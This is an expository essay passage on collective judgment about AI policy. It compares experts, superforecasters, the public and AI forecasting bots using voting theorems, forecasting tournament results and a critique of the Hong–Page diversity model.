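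Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that people need not avoid discussing a question before they vote on it, even though discussion gives them more influences in common. In their theorem, discussion is one of the shared circumstances, so it does not threaten the kind of independence that the theorem needs. Discussion helps when it turns hard problems into easy ones, for example by bringing out the flaw in a misleading test. It can also make easy problems hard, for example by spreading a false rumour.

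### Whether the public's errors cancel

Many economists and political scientists used to accept that voters know little about policy but thought this didn't matter much. They argued that ignorant errors fall on both sides and cancel out, which leaves the decision to the people who know something. Suppose 100 of the 1,001 citizens know the right answer and the other 901 toss coins. The average competence is again 0.55, and the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

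The economist Bryan Caplan attacks this argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He writes that voters gravitate to the same mistakes, and that "they do not cancel each other out; they compound". Even a small shared tendency to err can make the majority wrong more often than right. If the 901 uninformed citizens are right 44 per cent of the time instead of 50, the majority is right only about 39 per cent of the time, even though the other 100 citizens know the answer.

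Caplan compares some public beliefs with known facts. In one American survey, 41 per cent of respondents named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14 per cent named Social Security. For questions that figures cannot settle, he compares the public's beliefs with those of experts. One survey asked economists and the public why the economy was not doing better. Of the non-economists, 47 per cent called "too many immigrants" a major reason, while 80 per cent of the economists said it was not a reason at all.

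Economists' high incomes and secure jobs explain only a small part of the gap between their opinions and the public's. When Caplan adjusted for income, income growth, job security, gender and race, the gap narrowed mildly. Adjusting for party and ideology made it slightly wider, because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat.

Like Porter and Gibbons, Caplan argues that voters make these errors because a false political belief does little harm to the person who holds it, compared with, say, a false belief about the dangers of heavy drinking. People can therefore believe whatever feels good about politics. Caplan calls this irrationality and distinguishes it from ignorance, which would make people uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

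Brennan reaches a similar verdict in *Against Democracy* (2016), which sorts citizens into three types. "Hobbits" know and care little about politics. "Hooligans" have firm opinions and some knowledge, but look only for evidence that supports their side. "Vulcans" follow the evidence without bias. Brennan thinks most people are close to one of the first two types, and that hooligans who deliberated together would mainly defend their own side.

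If Caplan and Brennan are right about AI, including more of the public would make decisions worse. One error on Caplan's list bears directly on AI. He says the public sees dangerous downsizing where economists see a useful reallocation of labour. He also mentions evidence of systematic errors about toxic chemicals and cancer, which, like AI, are technical subjects that frighten people.

But the comparison with economists is still weak in one respect. Caplan's adjustments can detect a bias that comes from economists' incomes or politics, but not a mistake that economists share because they learned the same theories. Caplan published the essay in November 2006, about a year before Dietrich and Spiekermann's panel of economists goes wrong. The risk of shared mistakes makes a gap between experts and the public weaker evidence of public error in a young field, where experts have had less chance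 to discover their own mistakes. Most economic experience of labour-saving machines, for example, comes from machines that could do only a few kinds of work. This objection doesn't show that the public was right about immigration, and it doesn't affect the finding on foreign aid.

Another reply is that systematic error on one subject doesn't establish systematic error on another. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem allows for hard problems as long as easy ones are more common. To extend Caplan's case to AI, someone would have to show that the public leans the wrong way on most of the AI questions that matter, by [measuring its accuracy on those questions](#) rather than citing surveys about the economy.

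Caplan's explanation also applies to experts. If people believe whatever has the fewest bad consequences for them, then an engineer whose shares would lose value if a release were cancelled has a reason to believe the model is safe. An outsider with no stake may find it easier to admit the danger. Experts usually suffer more than voters for being wrong, because their colleagues notice and remember. But that discipline works poorly when everyone in a field makes the same mistake.

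### Weighting votes by competence

So far each group has contained people of equal competence, but *Aggregating information by voting* notes that on any issue some voters have substantial expertise and others know very little. Simple majority rule can waste what the experts know. If two citizens who are each right 55 per cent of the time join an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, and the three decide by majority, the chance of a correct decision falls from 80 per cent to about 70. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

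If we knew everyone's competence, we could give better judges' votes more weight. For independent voters and two equally likely options, the rule that is most often right weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's probability of being right.

The formula treats each vote as evidence. When an expert who is right 80% of the time says that a model is safe, that vote is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't, because 0.80/0.20 is 4. For a citizen who is right 55% of the time, the ratio is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. If the votes are independent, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. The expert's weight is 1.386 and the citizen's is 0.201, so one expert counts for about seven citizens. Someone who does no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right 48% of the time gets a negative weight, so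 their vote counts for the other side.

A group of seven citizens still judges less well than one expert, because its majority is right only about 61 per cent of the time. Seven citizens balance the expert when they all vote the other way, and a larger group does so when it votes against the expert by a margin of seven. A group needs about 70 citizens to produce that margin on average, and the majority in a group of that size is right as often as the expert.

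The same mathematics that shows how a large public can outperform five experts can therefore also support using a somewhat larger panel of experts. A jury of 21 independent experts at 0.80 is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, as often as the 1,001 citizens. Condorcet's theorem compares larger and smaller groups of equally good judges, so it gives no general reason to prefer many people to a few better ones. A defender of expert shortcuts could accept the proof and increase the panel from five experts to 21.

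The theorem can also support epistocracy through weighted votes. Caplan suggests giving graduates an extra vote, as Britain did before 1949, and Brennan considers both giving extra votes to people who pass an exam and taking the vote away from those who fail. The formula supports extra votes better than exclusion, because even a weak judge adds some information if weighted correctly. If the five experts and the 1,001 citizens vote together with the best weights, their chance of error is about 2 in 10,000, compared with about 7 in 10,000 for the citizens alone.

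However, these weights are correct only if the votes are independent. Five experts who always agree because they have read the same test results provide no more evidence than one of them, so together they deserve seven votes, not 35. And it may be impossible to find 21 independent experts on a new model's safeguards if only its developer has tested those safeguards thoroughly.

Someone also has to measure competence. An exam in machine learning tests knowledge, but the formula requires a person's probability of being right about the particular question, and people can know a great deal and still judge badly, as Brennan's own hooligans do. An exam may also select people who learned the same things in the same places, which would make their errors more correlated. Past forecasts are a better guide where they exist, but nobody has a record of forecasting whether systems more capable than any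 yet built will be safe.

This uncertainty supports Estlund's objection that reasonable people will not agree on who the better judges are. Those who lost their vote could then rightly object to being ruled by the rest. That is a strong reason against taking away people's votes in general elections, but a weaker one against choosing a technical panel to answer one factual question, since the panel's members need not rule anybody.

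### Averaging estimates

Forecasts about AI are often numbers, such as how many months other developers will need to match a model that one company is withholding. A group can make such a forecast by averaging its members' estimates. The best-known example of a crowd doing this well comes from a cattle fair in 1906, where the scientist Francis Galton collected guesses of the slaughtered weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight.

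If the estimates are independent and have no shared tendency to be too high or too low, their average approaches the truth as the group grows. For any group of any size, the diversity prediction theorem describes exactly how the average relates to the individual guesses:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The crowd's squared error is the squared difference between the average guess and the truth. The variance is the average squared difference between each guess and the average guess, so it measures how much the members disagree. For the proof, we write each person's error as their guess minus the average guess, plus the average guess minus the truth. When we square these errors and average them, the cross terms disappear because the differences between the guesses and their average sum to zero, which leaves the variance plus the crowd's squared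 error.

Suppose the true answer to the question about other developers is 10 months, and three different panels of forecasters each make three guesses.

| Guesses (months) | Average guess | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 14, 15 | 14 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16 |
| 4, 12, 17 | 11 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 1 |
| 4, 20, 24 | 16 | 110.7 | 74.7 | 36 |

The forecasters who guessed 13, 14 and 15 are individually the most accurate, but they all err in the same direction, so averaging hardly helps them. The panel that guessed 4, 12 and 17 has less accurate members but a much better average, because their errors fall on both sides of the truth. A group of less accurate people can beat a group of experts in this way. The panel that guessed 4, 20 and 24 disagrees even more but has the worst average, because compared with the second panel, its members' individual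 errors are larger by more than their disagreement is.

The theorem guarantees that the crowd's squared error is no larger than its members' average squared error, but the best member can still beat the crowd. In that panel, the person who guessed 13 has a squared error of 9, compared with the panel's 16.

A very diverse group can still be very wrong if its members' individual errors are large enough, which advocates of diversity sometimes overlook. Romaniega (2023) raises this objection in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, reporting that Scott Page, who popularised the diversity prediction theorem, told students in a lecture that a large collective error requires low diversity. Adding variance does not necessarily reduce the crowd's error, because changing the guesses usually changes the average individual error as well. Page makes the same point in a later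 book, writing that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

Before the truth is known, we can see how much forecasters disagree but not how large their errors are. A wide spread of estimates is therefore no evidence that their average is accurate, and a narrow spread is not good evidence either, since the forecasters may have relied on the same source.

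Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging much as they limit the benefit of voting. If forecasters are equally accurate and have no overall bias, but the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.2, the average of infinitely many forecasts is only as accurate as the average of five independent ones. Adding another colleague to a panel of twenty forecasters from one laboratory would therefore usually help less than adding an equally accurate outsider who relies on different evidence.

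## How well experts, forecasters and the public have judged AI

Defenders of expert shortcuts assume that people who know AI well judge it more accurately than others do. We can check this for some questions by comparing forecasts of events by a given date with what happened. Since 2022, researchers have put the same questions about AI to specialists, skilled forecasters with no special knowledge of AI, and members of the public.

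### A tournament about catastrophe

The first large comparison was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, people who had predicted events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. The 169 participants worked through four stages of forecasting and argument. The institute rewarded them for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

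The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups argued for months, with rewards for persuading people, but their estimates hardly moved any closer.

The experts may have understood dangers that the generalists missed. But people who think AI could kill everyone are also more likely to make a career of studying that danger, so the experts' views may partly explain why they became experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with sensitivity to how a question is worded. Some of the samples were also very small. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a probability of 9 per cent from domain experts and 1 per cent from superforecasters that the philosopher Nick Bostrom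 would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, but only five domain experts had answered.

Some decisions depend less than one might expect on which group is right, because a government that trusted only the superforecasters would still face an enormous risk. In a population of eight billion, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent chance to 240 million.

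### Scoring the forecasts

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* came out, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the gap between an average participant and one at the 3rd percentile.

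This is good evidence that experts judge better than the public, at least when individuals are compared. It is weaker evidence for leaving decisions to AI scientists in particular, because people whose only qualification was skill at forecasting did just as well. Individual members of neither group beat a rule that always predicts no change, though the rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

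Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Four questions covered three benchmarks for language models and the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Domain experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent.

Domain experts were less accurate than superforecasters about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but only AI advanced quickly. Some of the experts' better record on AI may therefore come from optimism about the technology they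 work on rather than superior knowledge of it.

The scores also support averaging forecasts. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. To know whether averaging would help the public in the same way, we need the public's median forecasts as well as its individual scores. A newer panel provides them.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025

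The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. In the panel's first three rounds, in 2025, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71 per cent of comparisons and more in 21 per cent.

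Several of the panel's questions can already be compared with what happened. One was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Another, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), was whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A third, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was about the longest software tasks that an AI model completes 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The table also includes the Olympiad question from the 2022 tournament. A dash marks a missing figure.

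| Forecast, with the year people made it | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022) | 8.6% | 2.3% | – | Gold level in July 2025 |
| AI saturates FrontierMath by the end of 2030 (2025) | 23% of experts | – | 6% of the public | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 (2025) | 20% | 20% | Similar | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 |
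| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 (spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

These surprises were all in the same direction, which suggests a shared bias, although any one of them could have occurred even if a forecast of 20 per cent was sound. The public's forecasts were as far off as the experts' or further. The public's median pools the judgments of more than a thousand people, so their individual errors evidently did not cancel out. Caplan described the same pattern in voters' beliefs about economics, except that here the experts shared the public's mistake to a lesser degree.

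The Millennium question also shows that forecasting is a skill of its own. Experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would succeed by 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2 per cent for 2027, but at 40 per cent for 2030. A proof from November 2026 cannot count by 2027, so the experts were too high for that year, though they look too low for 2030.

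People who follow AI closely can forecast its progress well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media account. Half of them expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The full group's median forecast for the top score on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual top score was 40.7 per cent. The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenues of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

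Their worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges. They expected a score of 62 per cent, and the best model reached 82. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. So these well-informed forecasters underestimated the abilities that matter most when a company decides whether to release a model that may help attackers. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because they wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting such results.

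### Long-range forecasts and the revision of November 2026

Forecasts of human-level AI are much harder to score, because most of the predicted dates are still to come. In an early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted that predictions tended to put human-level AI about 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Their own respondents gave it roughly a 50 per cent chance of arriving by mid-century. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, expert surveys have since moved consistently towards earlier dates.

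That consistency is a reason for doubt. A forecaster who has properly accounted for the evidence should not be able to guess the direction of the next revision, because the forecast should already include anything that would make it predictable. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that experts as a group were too slow to believe the evidence they had.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates unusually fast in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change. They said that better models and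 evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were responding to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of this by November had been less than 4 per cent.

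Kokotajlo had expected faster progress than the other authors, and had previously given even odds that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. All the authors now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but these authors had grown more confident just before the surprise, which should worry anyone who wants to rely on expert forecasts. Other experts had expected much slower progress. In spring 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a 25 per cent chance of its coming by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 roughly 20 per cent. The panel answered before METR's report, so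 its members may have brought their dates forward since.

The report also shows how experts can come to share errors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single influence on their revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes many other people revising their forecasts in response, including Paul Christiano, although many sceptics remain. If METR misread the evidence, all these revisions are wrong for the same reason, so the number of people who made them is little evidence that they are right.

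Secrecy also narrows the gap between experts and everyone else. An AI researcher outside METR and Anthropic can judge METR's methods better than a nurse can, but neither can inspect the redacted evidence, so both have to decide how far to trust METR.

### What divides the experts

People on the LEAP panel who work in the AI industry did not generally predict faster progress than economists did, though one might expect them to, whether from better knowledge or from self-interest. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of professions on every question about the pace of AI and found a statistically significant difference in only 7.8 per cent of the 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5 per cent.

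This counts against the suspicion that financial interest distorts forecasts throughout the industry. It is weaker evidence about the companies that decide whether to release the most advanced models, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for the five leading companies. The heads of those companies predicted much faster progress than the panel did.

Within each profession, however, experts disagree widely. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. Their written reasons, as summarised by LEAP, suggest that they weighed the same evidence differently. Those with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as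 corporate talk. Some took AI's success at the Mathematical Olympiad as a sign of progress to come, while others replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques and the prize problems can take whole careers.

An advisory panel of an economist and a computer scientist might therefore produce forecasts no more varied than those of two computer scientists. Asking candidates what evidence they find convincing, and choosing people who give different answers, would work better.

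The disagreement also limits what a government can learn by consulting experts, because whoever appoints a commission can determine its conclusion by choosing its members, perhaps without meaning to. In 2025, a commission drawn from the most confident quarter of experts would have told the government to expect AI to help solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics by 2040, while one drawn from the least confident quarter would have told it not to.

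### Concern and accuracy

The public worries more about AI than experts do. In the spring 2026 round of LEAP, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Experts were also much more likely to expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions (58.3 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent of the public). But about two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming personal relationships.

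Such figures don't test who understands AI, because a person can be worried about AI without predicting anything that could turn out false. Two people who both give extinction a 3 per cent chance may feel very differently about it, but later events couldn't show that one had forecast better than the other. People on both sides still read the figures as a test, so whether AI causes a disaster will seem to settle whether the worried public or the optimistic experts were right.

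The LEAP results make it especially hard to attribute public concern to an expectation of powerful AI, because the public expects slower progress than experts do, yet is less hopeful about the result. Some people may doubt that the gains will reach them, or that the companies will behave well. In the Quinnipiac poll mentioned earlier, most Americans said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies. Machine learning researchers have no obvious advantage over the public in judging people and institutions like these.

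Polls can also exaggerate how much the public thinks about AI. Nearly everyone in the Quinnipiac poll wanted safety guardrails, but a question that mentions AI prompts people to give a view on it. When pollsters asked Americans in 2025 for the country's most important problem, only about 0.6 per cent named computers or advancing technology. The forecasters Epoch AI scored had expected 2 per cent. So people who spend their time on AI overestimated how often other people think of it, which is a reason not to rely on their guesses about the public's priorities.

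### Why good scores say little about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into quartiles by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared their estimates of the risks of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the participants' records give little reason to favor either the high estimates or the low ones. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were also about as accurate as those who expected them later.

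A forecaster could also have scored well in the tournament by habitually expecting little to change, because predicting no change worked on many of its questions. That habit would be dangerous in judging AI, since it would lead someone to dismiss any catastrophe that has never happened before.

Waiting will also do little to show which group estimated the risk better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 per cent chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts gave it 97 per cent. If humanity does avoid it, that result would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. It would take about a hundred independent centuries of similar danger, all without an extinction, to favour them by 14 to 1.

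EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. If a panel of AI experts asks for deference on extinction because of its record on benchmarks, it is applying that record to a kind of question on which nobody has a record.

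### When the best forecaster may be a machine

The debate about expert shortcuts compares groups of people, but AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

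Defenders of small expert groups can cite the same contest. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the top ten and trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. Adding many weaker judges made the group less accurate, which is consistent with the theory of voting and averaging.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found, on a separate test, that AI models probably now match superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that language models had already overtaken the typical member of the public. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

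This weakens one argument for giving decisions to experts. A citizens' panel that wants to know when rival developers will match a withheld model can now ask the same system that an expert commission would use. The citizens would still need human experts to explain the answer and to notice when the question was badly put, but they would no longer depend on the experts' predictions.

Policy usually depends on harder, conditional questions, though, such as how much a six-month delay would change the chance of a major cyberattack. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still have to test. Relying on a few AI systems would also create a new source of correlated error, since a commission and a citizens' panel that consulted the same model would both repeat its mistakes. If that model came from the company whose release they were reviewing, both would be taking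 advice from an interested party.

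## Diverse problem solvers: the Hong–Page model and Landemore's argument

A vote or an average combines answers people already have, but policy design often begins before anyone has a good one. For example, officials dealing with an AI model that may help attackers could combine staged release, vetted access, monitoring and deadlines for repairing software in thousands of ways, and they will think of only a few. Landemore and others argue that a diverse group will search such possibilities better than a group of the most able individuals. They rely mainly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which Cremer and Kemp also cited in arguing for democratising risk.

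### Ten solvers on a circle

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) simulated a search on a circle of 2,000 positions. Each position stands for a possible solution and has a random value between 0 and 100. The "solvers" are simple rules for finding high values.

A solver has three different jumps, each from 1 to 12 positions long, and tries them in a fixed order. For example, a solver with jumps of 1, 4 and 11 that starts at position 500 first checks position 501 and moves there only if the value is higher. From its current position, it then tries 4, then 11, then 1 again, and so on, until none of the three jumps leads to a higher value. The position where it stops is a local optimum for that solver. There may be much better positions on the circle, but the solver cannot reach them.

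There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by the average value they reached from all starting positions. They then put the ten best in one team and ten random ones in another. In each team, one solver searches until it gets stuck, and the next takes over from that position. After the tenth solver's turn, the first tries again, and the search ends only when no member can find an improvement. The table gives the average results over 50 trials, including trials with larger teams and longer jumps.

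| Teams | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, jumps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, jumps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, jumps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random teams did better even though their members were individually worse. In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 when each worked alone, and the ten random ones averaged 85.6.

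This happens because a team gets stuck only where all its members are stuck. The best solvers tend to have the same jumps, so when one of them can go no further, the next often can't either. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation with jumps of up to 20 and published an example of each kind of team. The ten best solvers had only 10 of the 20 possible jumps between them, and three of them used the same three jumps in different orders. The ten random solvers had 19 between them.

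The random team's advantage was only about two points out of 100. Choosing its members at random also carried little risk, because in that typical run the worst of all the solvers scored 84.3 and the best 87.3. People differ much more than these solvers did in how well they can judge a technical question about AI. A randomly chosen citizen may have no idea how to find a weakness in a power company's network, while a specialist may have found hundreds.

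### A theorem that depends on clones

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Hong and Page summarise with the phrase "diversity trumps ability". Critics have listed its assumptions more fully than the original paper did. In words, they are:

1. Everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and one solution is better than all the others.
2. No solver ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
3. The problem is hard, so no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
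4. The solvers are diverse, so at every solution short of the best, at least one of them can find an improvement.
5. One solver has a higher average score than any other.
6. A team gets stuck only where all its members are stuck.
7. Whoever picks the teams can pick the same solver many times over.

Thompson showed that the theorem is false unless we also assume that no two solutions have the same value. Otherwise, a team could move back and forth between two equally good solutions and never reach the best one.

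Given these assumptions, there is some team size at which randomly drawn solvers outperform an equal number of the best solvers from a large enough pool. The proof first shows that a large enough random team will almost certainly contain every solver needed to reach the best solution. It then shows that a large enough pool will contain so many copies of the single best solver that the "best" team consists entirely of copies. They all get stuck in the same places, so the team does no better than one of them alone.

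Romaniega gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, with values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and three solvers, whom we call Ana, Ben and Cai. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Ana | Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.5) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1) | d | d | d |
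| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

Ana is the best solver. If she starts at a, however, she gets to b and can go no further. Ben is worse on average, but he can move from b to c. Here is how teams of two do when they take turns:

| Team | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and a clone of Ana | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
| Ana and Cai | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
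| Ben and Cai | c | c | c | d | 0.8125 |
| Ana and Ben | d | d | d | d | 1 |

Ben and Cai are each worse than Ana, but together they beat her or any number of her clones. (Romaniega writes that a team without Ana cannot outperform her, but that is not true of these averages.) Ana and Ben do better still, because from any starting point one of them can always continue until they reach d.

Suppose we draw ten solvers at random, allowing repeats. The team will include both Ana and Ben about 97 per cent of the time, so it will nearly always find the best solution. To form the "best" team, suppose we draw a hundred solvers and keep the top ten. About a third of the hundred will be copies of Ana, so they will fill all ten places and the team will average 0.75. The random team does much better, mainly because it usually includes Ben, who can help Ana.

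If we don't allow clones, the result depends on who joins Ana, because Ben and Cai tie for second place. A selector who chose Cai would get a team that averages 0.75, which is worse than Ben and Cai without Ana. A selector who chose Ben would get a perfect team. So banning clones does not guarantee that the team with the highest individual scores does best. The selector can't tell from individual scores that Ben can do something Ana can't, while Cai adds nothing to what she can do.

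Thompson objects that the assumption about clones may suit algorithms but doesn't suit people. Ten copies of a house-painting program would all paint the same wall, whereas ten human painters would divide up the house. Hong and Page had already written that the solvers are identical only in the simple version of their theorem, and that in a more general version the best solvers become similar but not the same.

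This reply helps, but the similarity still comes from choosing from a very large pool. A government that wants ten advisers on AI security may have a few hundred serious candidates, and it can pass over a candidate who would contribute the same things as another. Real experts probably fall between identical solvers and solvers with nothing in common, since many share training and tools.

### From the model to the whole public

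Landemore's argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013) can be set out as follows:

1. When a problem is hard, a group's cognitive diversity matters more to its success than its members' individual ability.
2. Including more people makes a group more cognitively diverse.
3. Nobody can predict which problems a political community will face, so nobody can select beforehand the people whose ways of thinking it will need.

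Landemore concludes that letting everyone deliberate on equal terms and then decide by majority vote is likely to produce better decisions than rule by a selected few.

The first premise comes from Hong and Page. Landemore calls the second "Numbers Trump Ability". *Democracy as the rule of a small many* (Kelly, 2014) quotes her qualification that more is smarter "at least up to the point of deliberative feasibility", meaning the largest number of people who can hold a productive discussion. When there are too many people for that, Landemore would choose representatives by lottery. Elections tend to bring socially and economically similar people to power, so an elected assembly is likely to be less diverse than the population.

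The third premise is the main reason not to appoint experts, because the questions about AI change. If a government knew they would all concern, say, the security of data centres, it could look for people who had answered such questions well. But an AI commission chosen in 2023 for its knowledge of how chatbots mislead people would, by 2026, have had to judge models that discover thousands of weaknesses in software.

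Romaniega argues that uncertainty is also a reason not to include everyone. If we can't predict the problems, we can't predict who will be competent to deal with them, and some of the people we include may lead the group away from a good solution. On this view, we should respond to uncertainty by including everyone above some threshold of ability, which would be a form of epistocracy.

Landemore answered this in a debate with Brennan, arguing that one more uninformed voice may delay the outcome but will not spoil it, because deliberation filters out bad contributions. This is true in Hong and Page's model because the model assumes that no solver ever replaces a solution with a worse one. But only evidence about real groups can show how well deliberation filters out bad ideas about AI.

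The third premise gives good reason to worry about a standing commission like the one Sunstein proposes, whose members would have to deal with whatever AI companies invent during their terms. The worry is much weaker for a panel that a government convenes to judge one model's safeguards, since the government can choose the members after it knows the question.

### Diversity or randomness

Thompson makes two main objections to Hong and Page. The first is that the theorem is trivial, because it assumes that one solver alone will sometimes fail and that all the solvers together will always succeed, then concludes that the whole group does better than one solver. The Ana example supports this objection, since once we know that Ana can get stuck at b and that Ben can help her, we hardly need probability theory to conclude that a team with both will beat a team of Anas.

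A trivial theorem can still be true and useful, but a government needs other evidence that the assumptions hold for the problem it faces. Landemore has called it remarkable that a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega points out that the theorem gets this result by assuming that a group of Einsteins does no better than a single Einstein.

Thompson also objects to the simulation. Computer scientists have long known that adding randomness can improve an algorithm, and Thompson argues that this explains the random team's success. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should do best. Thompson built several teams of ten with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and each did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

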